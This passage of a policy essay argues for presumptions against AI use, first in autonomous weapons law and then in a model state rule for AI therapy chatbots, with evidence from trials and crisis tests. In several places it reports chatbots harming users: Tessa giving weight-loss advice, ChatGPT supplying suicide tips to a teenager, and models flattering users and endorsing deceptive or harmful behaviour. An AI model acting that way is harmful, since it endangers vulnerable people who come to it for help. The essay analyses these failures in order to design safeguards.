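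That still leaves a 10% chance that the house is a home. On the ordinary meaning of the Protocol, that counts as doubt, so the army must hold fire. But a British commander might decide that the doubt is not "substantial". A soldier can apply the rule without naming a figure, but software that acts on a score needs a threshold, so an engineer or officer has to choose a number that the treaty does not specify.

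The score also omits much of what the law requires. A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at that moment. The officers may have moved out in the morning, and a family may be asleep next door. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* argues that such judgements "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

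People are harder to classify than houses. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the thief wants to sell them for personal profit, the thief remains protected. If the thief is taking them to help the enemy, soldiers may lawfully shoot, but only during the theft. Camera footage would look the same in both cases. It may also be too ambiguous to distinguish a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender from one who is about to raise it. A wounded soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

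### Approving the weapon in advance

Nobody can hold a hearing during an attack, so part of the decision has to be made earlier. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC thinks the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use, which requires the reviewer to be able to understand and predict its behaviour. The state has to review the weapon again if a later change, including one made through machine learning, affects how it selects or attacks targets.

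The United States has its own procedure for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it qualifies for a specific exemption. The Department of Defense has said this review adds to the testing and oversight that every weapon gets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists further conditions, such as realistic training for operators and an interface that is "readily understandable" to them.

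| | Presumption against use | Article 36 review | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence? | A separate regulator | The state that wants the weapon | Senior officials of the ministry that wants the weapon |
| What if doubt remains? | The use stays forbidden | The article does not specify | The programme lacks approval, but may get a waiver |
| Does the public see the reasons? | It should | The article does not require it | Rarely |

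The directive is the closer of the two to a presumption against use, because a covered weapon cannot go ahead without approval. It also applies earlier than drug law does, before anyone has built the product. But outsiders can hardly tell whether the review stops anything. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no programme had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. By August 2023 the process had started for at least one system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), but officials would not say which.

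The directive may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a public announcement of a new text. The memorandum aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a fast rewrite could shorten testing and weaken commanders' control over the use of force. A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but the executive can rewrite the standard in private, just as it dropped the presumption of denial for AI chips.

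Both procedures also depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition leaves out software that only recommends targets to a person. If such software lists 200 houses, an officer who spends twenty seconds on each can approve them all in just over an hour. CSIS, an American think tank, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A presumption should cover target-selection software too, because armies could otherwise avoid the presumption by adding an "approve" button. The European Commission's draft guidelines would close this loophole for civilian AI.

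### Whether the law needs a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because users would be attacking without a good idea of what they would hit. The second would cover weapons designed or used to attack people. Someone who switches on such a weapon does not know whom it will strike, so they cannot judge whether that person will be wounded or surrendering at the time.

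For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on:

- targets, which would have to be military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars;
- the area, the duration and the number of strikes;
- places, so that no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- supervision, so that a person can step in and switch the weapon off.

These limits follow from the same reasoning. When switching the weapon on, a commander has to judge every strike it might make, which is possible only if those strikes are few and similar. An enemy submarine remains a military target from one hour to the next, but a truck that carried troops in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon. The ICRC adds that most autonomous weapons in use already operate within such limits, such as those that shoot down missiles at sea under human supervision. It also finds that bans work best when they are adopted before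 armies rely on a weapon. States banned blinding lasers before anyone used them in battle, whereas some military powers still refuse to give up anti-personnel landmines.

Some of the ICRC's case depends on facts that could change. It holds that only humans can reliably interpret an ambiguous gesture, though it accepts that humans also find such judgements hard. If a trial compared a machine with tired, frightened soldiers, the machine might do better. But the ICRC also argues that the law requires people to make these judgements and answer for them, and no test result could answer that argument. The anti-personnel autonomous weapons it wants banned therefore belong with the uses that call for a conclusive presumption, while its proposed limits on other autonomous weapons could define what must be shown to rebut a presumption against them.

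Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, also calls for a treaty, but puts more weight on accountability. If an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong house, the commander may not have foreseen it, the programmer may be in another country, and the weapon itself cannot be tried. The ICRC in effect replies that whoever launches an attack remains responsible for it. The principle is clear, but a prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew about the software. Human Rights Watch's 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* also covers police use of such weapons, which the ICRC's paper does not.

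Other governments think existing law is enough. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. They are right that existing law covers these weapons, and the ICRC agrees that it applies to every weapon, but governments disagree about what it requires. States that cannot agree on how much doubt protects a house from attack are unlikely to set the same threshold in their software.

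The question reached a critical point in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at the end of a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly led the push for a binding protocol. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the Stop Killer Robots campaign's count of supporters, which according to JURIST includes states that are only open to negotiating.

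The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked the negotiations. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC said it regretted the result.

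The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. This is the opposite of a presumption against use, because armies may deploy any autonomous weapon they consider lawful until every objecting government agrees to a limit.

### When the army judges its own case

A treaty would set common limits but would not by itself change who applies them. The army that wants to fire also decides, usually in secret, whether its evidence is good enough. Even an honest officer can decide badly, because waiting may get the officer's own soldiers killed, and nobody represents the people in the targeted house.

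The United States showed in 2025 and 2026 how easily a military can weaken its own checks. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised against ending the programme, that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. None of this shows that AI chose the targets or that the programme would have prevented those deaths.

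The military's count of civilian deaths is also uncertain. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, Zahn (2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims.

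An undercount would distort any later review of a weapon. Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 500 strikes, 20 of them on civilian homes, and the army recognises only five of those mistakes. The army will record an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 4%. If reviewers use these records to approve the next version, they will think the weapon makes a quarter as many mistakes as it does.

Suppliers could act as an outside check by refusing some uses of their products, but the Pentagon has moved to prevent this. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a 2026 policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. Under such a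 policy, the only remaining limit is the law as the Pentagon interprets it, though there is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights.

Outside reviewers can approve a weapon for limited uses in advance, though they cannot help in the seconds before a strike. An inspectorate with security clearance, answering to the legislature instead of the defence ministry, could test the weapon on scenes that the army had not chosen, including surrendering soldiers and a realistic share of ordinary homes. It might then approve a ship's gun for use against incoming missiles, in waters closed to civilian traffic, for six hours at a time. The captain would still have to check that those conditions held, but that is much easier than judging whether each target is lawful.

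The inspectorate should also check strikes afterwards, using the weapon's logs and reports from hospitals, families and journalists. By the rule of three, about 300 representative strikes without a mistake would show that fewer than 1 in 100 hit the wrong target. Investigators should count strikes at any sites they can't reach as unknown, not as successes.

Target profiles and thresholds can justifiably be kept secret, because an enemy that knows exactly how a weapon identifies targets can disguise its tanks or make a school look like a barracks. This does not justify hiding how many weapons officials reviewed, refused or exempted. In 2019, the Pentagon disclosed the number reviewed, which was then zero, without revealing anything about any weapon.

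A state fighting for survival may ignore an inspectorate, and no legal drafting can fully prevent that. Civilian agencies do not have that excuse, so a police force that wants to use facial recognition, or a public hospital that wants triage software, should have to convince a body outside its own chain of command.

Urgent decisions in civilian life need the same approach as those in war. The ambulance software may give a confidence score for each call, but a dispatcher with a caller on the line has no time to work out what 90% means. The regulator should therefore approve in advance the score below which a human dispatcher takes over, and test that threshold on the mix of calls the centre actually receives.

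## Worked example: a presumption against AI therapy chatbots

American states have tried several ways of regulating chatbots that act as therapists. Illinois bans them, Utah allows them if their suppliers follow certain rules, and California's legislature has passed two bills about children. None of these measures requires a company to convince a regulator that its chatbot is safe before people use it.

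### What three states did

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for appointments, billing and notes, but not to talk with clients therapeutically, make its own therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. No trial result can lift the ban, so it works as a conclusive presumption. The Act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", which gives companies a reason to avoid calling their products therapy.

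The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and cover generative chatbots that a supplier presents as therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the supplier may not sell users' conversations. If the state accuses a supplier of practising without a licence, the supplier has a defence if it proves that it filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier tests that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than a licensed therapist would. That is a demanding comparison, but the supplier files only the policy, not the test results, and no official has to approve either. The bill's summary refers to "rebuttable presumptions", but the text contains only the defence.

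California's AB 1064 came closer to a presumption against use. It would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot, which holds human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with the user, unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm (CalMatters' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*). An earlier draft listed attempts at therapy among the triggers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Late amendments significantly narrowed the bill (California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*). It passed in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October (BillTrack50's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025)).

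Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a total ban for minors. His fear was reasonable, because no company can prove that a large language model will never give a harmful reply.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They dropped it after critics called for using the normal legislative process instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The bill that followed became Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

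Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), a company that admits children must assess the risks of each new or substantially modified companion chatbot before it reaches users. By default, a child may chat for at most two hours a day. An outside auditor must check compliance every two years, starting by 2029 for existing chatbots. Legislators removed an earlier version's general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk to minors.

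The clause on therapy requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child, unless the chatbot was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The clause uses the word "regulated" rather than "approved", so it doesn't specify whether the FDA must first have found the chatbot effective for children.

| Law | Starting position for AI therapy | What changes it | Who approves the chatbot first |
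|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Forbidden | Only a new law | Nobody can |
| Utah, 2025 | Allowed, with duties | A violation brings fines | Nobody |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed) | Companion chatbots forbidden for children | No foreseeable capacity for listed harms | Nobody |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Companies must try to prevent it for children | FDA regulation as a medical device | Perhaps the FDA |

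### A model rule

A state that wanted a presumption against use could adopt the following rule. In this rule, a "dangerous reply" is one that gives a method of suicide or self-harm, or that fails to direct someone in clear danger to human help.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody may offer people in the state a generative chatbot that its provider presents as treating a mental health condition, or that a reasonable user would believe does so, without permission. The provider of a general chatbot must either apply or take reasonable measures to stop it from giving such treatment. |
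| Applicant | The company that offers the chatbot to users |
| Proposition | For a stated version and group of users, the chatbot improves symptoms more than a good self-help programme, makes no more users seriously worse, and gives a dangerous reply in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations. |
| Standard | The applicant bears the burden of persuasion. It must show the crisis limit with 95% confidence and the benefit in two independent trials. The regulator fixes the margin for users who get worse before the trials start. |
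| Evidence | Registered randomised trials, plus a crisis test by a laboratory that the regulator chooses |
| Decision-maker | A unit of the state health department with its own clinicians and statisticians |
| Deadline | 90 days from a complete application. A new chatbot stays off the market until then. Existing ones have a year to apply or close. |
| Conditions | After one good trial and a passed crisis test, up to 5,000 adults may use the chatbot for a year, with clinicians on duty. |
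| Withdrawal | The regulator can suspend permission at once and must hold a hearing within ten days. Permission ends if the evidence was false, the second trial is late or the model changes without a new test. |

The trigger borrows Utah's "reasonable person" test because companies could avoid a simpler trigger, based only on advertising, by changing their slogans. Like Utah's law, it excludes scripted breathing exercises and tools that only find the user a human therapist.

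As with the ambulance software, the company offering the service is responsible for the whole system. The developer of the underlying model may know the model better, but does not choose the instructions, the users or the emergency procedures.

The proposition compares the chatbot with a self-help programme instead of using Utah's comparison or California's. Few users of a therapy chatbot would otherwise be seeing a licensed therapist that week, so self-help is closer to what they would get. "No worse than self-help" would be easier to prove, but it could allow a product that adds danger and no benefit. The trials should count everyone assigned to each group, including those who give up. If people abandon workbooks but keep talking to chatbots, any improvement that follows then counts in the chatbot's favour.

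The numerical limit avoids the vagueness of "clear and convincing". By the rule of three, an applicant needs about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous reply. If one conversation contains a dangerous reply, the applicant needs about 4,750 in total. An applicant with a safe chatbot should choose the longer test. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous replies is 1 in 10,000 conversations, it has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one.

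Clinicians should write the test conversations, and the applicant should not see them beforehand. The conversations should develop over many messages, as real ones do, and include slang, hints and different languages. Grading 4,750 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 790 hours and cost roughly $80,000 at $100 an hour, which is cheap enough to require before even limited use. Waiting for enough real crises to accumulate would mean testing the chatbot on patients in crisis.

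The therapists' licensing board would be an obvious decision-maker, but its members may lose work to an approved chatbot. An office that promotes AI would be biased toward approval. A health department has less at stake, provided the legislature funds the unit.

A regulator that misses the 90-day deadline should have to answer to a court. The chatbot should not be approved automatically, even though that would be faster. The deadline is half the FDA's 180 days for drugs, partly because a speech restriction is harder to defend in court the longer it lasts.

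The cap of 5,000 users limits the damage if the tests missed something. Suppose one user in ten has a crisis conversation during the year. At the maximum permitted rate of dangerous replies, 5,000 users would receive about 0.5 in total, and a million users about 100. Unlimited use with a warning label would give the company more data but expose users to more dangerous replies.

The regulator can suspend a chatbot without proving that anyone died. But it should make the company tell users in advance where possible, and give them their records and a person to contact, to avoid the distress that Replika's users suffered.

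### What the evidence supports in practice

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues reported the trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to four weeks of Therabot (106 people) or to a waiting list (104 people).

| Average fall in symptom score after four weeks | Therabot | Waiting list |
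|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Concern about weight | 9.8 | 1.7 |

The rows use different scales, so they cannot be compared with each other. The effects are large for a mental health treatment and persisted at eight weeks. But people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, and their depression scores fell 43% as much as the Therabot group's. The trial cannot separate the effect of Therabot's advice from the effect of hope, attention or having something to do.

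Limbic, a British company, ran a trial with a stronger comparison. It gave 540 adults either a generative AI therapy app or a digital workbook. People used the app far more than the workbook, but anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups. If the second Therabot trial had the same result, Therabot would fail the model rule's test of benefit.

Staff also read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times for safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team. If those 15 cases were the only crises and Therabot had handled every one perfectly, the 95% upper limit on its rate of dangerous replies would still be about 18%, or 180 times the limit in the model rule.

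Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. A regulator should give these ratings little weight, because a harmful chatbot might also earn high ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users still came to trust the flattering AI and wanted to use it more.

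Studies of crisis replies have tested other chatbots. In 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians considered riskiest, but ChatGPT directly answered questions in the next-riskiest category 78% of the time. Each chatbot gave 3,000 replies, the number the crisis test requires, but repeats of the same 30 questions are not independent trials.

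In another 2025 study, Moore and colleagues found that leading language models responded appropriately to signs of suicidal thinking, delusions and other symptoms less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists. A rule would need to define dangerous replies carefully, because human therapists would also fail a rule that counted every inappropriate reply as dangerous.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them had one such conversation a week, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean over 1,000 dangerous replies a week. Today's models may do much better than those from 2025, but a regulator would have to test the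 version being offered.

By the end of 2025, federal regulators had mostly asked questions. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In November 2025 the FDA, which had not yet authorised any generative AI therapy device, asked its digital health advisers what evidence one should need. In 2024 it had cleared Rejoyn, a phone app that provides set exercises and lessons for adults who already take antidepressants. Rejoyn's maker had tested it against a sham app, which suggests that a therapy chatbot's maker could also use a more rigorous comparison than a waiting list.

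On this file, a regulator applying the model rule should decide as follows.

| Who would use Therabot | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with depression or anxiety, with clinic staff on duty | Refusal until it passes the crisis test, then conditional permission | One promising trial, but too few crises |
| Adults using it alone | Refusal | Staff supervised the trial |
| Adults at high risk of an eating disorder | Refusal, but a further trial | The trial measured concern about weight, not whether the disorder developed |
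| People with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis | Refusal | The trial excluded them |
| Children | Refusal | The trial enrolled only adults |

Nobody has qualified for full permission, which requires a second trial with a stronger comparison. The serious objection to these refusals is that people who cannot get Therabot may turn to an ordinary chatbot that nobody has tested as a therapist. This risk is a reason to make the crisis test quick, since passing it is the only remaining requirement for the first group to get supervised access. It is also a reason for the trigger to cover ordinary chatbots.

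### Ways around the rule

Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot about his depression every night for three months, and its provider has never mentioned therapy. Illinois's ban on offering therapy might not apply to the provider. California defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

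Under the model rule, the provider must either apply or take reasonable measures to prevent treatment. With those measures in place, the chatbot could still listen, explain what depression is and suggest a doctor, but it could not diagnose the man, set him a course of treatment and review his progress each week. A stricter limit would be a mistake. Illinois counts "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" as therapeutic communication in a clinical or professional setting, and applying that definition to general chatbots would stop them from comforting a widow. Some users will get round the measures by asking for a story about a therapist. The regulator can pose as users to test how easily this works.

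A company might instead rename its therapist a "wellness companion". FDA policy leaves low-risk general wellness products largely alone, so the label has some legal value. Under the model rule, the regulator would look at the app's advertisements, its customer reviews and a sample of conversations. An app that scores a user's depression and assigns exercises to reduce it is offering treatment, whatever the company calls it, but an app that suggests a regular bedtime is not. A sleep-coaching app that starts discussing panic attacks would be a hard case, and the company should be able to get a ruling before launch.

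Good evidence for a chatbot can stop applying once the chatbot is updated, as happened with Tessa, which was designed to prevent eating disorders. A randomised trial found that Tessa, then using scripted replies, reduced women's concerns about weight and shape. Its supplier later added generative AI, and in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa down after it gave users advice on losing weight. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment after a change that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance, but the company makes the initial decision about whether a change qualifies. The model rule requires a new crisis test, with fresh conversations, whenever the underlying model changes. Smaller changes could follow a plan that the regulator has approved in advance.

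A state can write its law to cover foreign companies. Adam's Law, for example, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, wherever the company is. Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no American office or bank account. The state could require a local agent and order app stores and payment companies to stop dealing with providers that lack permission. This would not stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and running it at home with instructions to act as a therapist, since no company would be offering a service that needs permission.

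### Free speech

The hardest legal problem for the model rule is that therapy is mostly talk. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a challenge to Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors, brought by Kaley Chiles, a counsellor in the state who used only conversation. Colorado argued that it was regulating a medical treatment, but the Court held 8–1 that calling speech a treatment does not turn it into conduct. The ban also discriminated between viewpoints, because counsellors could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

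The ruling does not settle whether a rule for chatbots would survive. Justice Elena Kagan called the ban a "textbook" example of viewpoint discrimination, SCOTUSblog reports, but thought a more neutral law might raise a harder question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). The majority also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, not opinions. This helps the state, because a crisis test resembles an examination of a therapist's competence. But the majority noted that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, so the tradition is short. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* treats the decision as a broader threat to states' power to protect children from harmful therapy.

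A drafter can lower the risk by keeping opinions out of the test. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court held that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide, even through words, but not merely for encouraging or advising it. The model rule therefore defines a dangerous reply as one that gives methods or omits a referral, so a chatbot would not fail for discussing whether suicide can ever be rational.

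Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. After a 14-year-old Florida boy died, his mother sued Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could rule. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, although the model has no rights of its own. They expect courts to treat an approval rule as an "administrative prior restraint", a requirement that an official permit speech before it happens, and to uphold the rule if its procedure has enough safeguards.

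Those safeguards could conflict with the presumption itself. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a court, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. If a court applied that rule in full, the regulator would have to prove the chatbot unsafe, which is the permissive default. In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, the controlling opinion kept the requirements of a quick decision and prompt review but dropped the burden of proof, because the city was not judging the content of particular works. The state's best argument is that it is likewise licensing a health service without judging content. That argument may fail because the crisis test examines what the chatbot says.

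The statute should therefore provide that if a court strikes down the permission requirement, companies must still run the crisis test, publish the result and pay for harm they cause. Liability is more likely to survive a challenge, because *Chiles* distinguished malpractice claims from Colorado's ban on the ground that a patient must prove an injury. Compulsory publication is more vulnerable. NetChoice is already challenging California's mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state is forcing platforms to "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*).

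### Federal law

Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. The order also called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, except those on child safety. A state could therefore pass its rule for children as a separate statute, which might survive if Congress overrode the rule for adults.

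Existing law on medical devices may be the more immediate obstacle. It bars states from adding safety or effectiveness requirements to those that federal law imposes on a device. In 2008 the Supreme Court applied this to block injury claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the FDA's full approval process. A company with an FDA-approved therapy chatbot could argue that a state's demand for a second trial is such an added requirement. The model rule should therefore accept full FDA approval as proof for the same version, users and purpose. The state would still decide on chatbots that the FDA had not reviewed, though a company could argue that its chatbot was a device and so also outside the state's authority.
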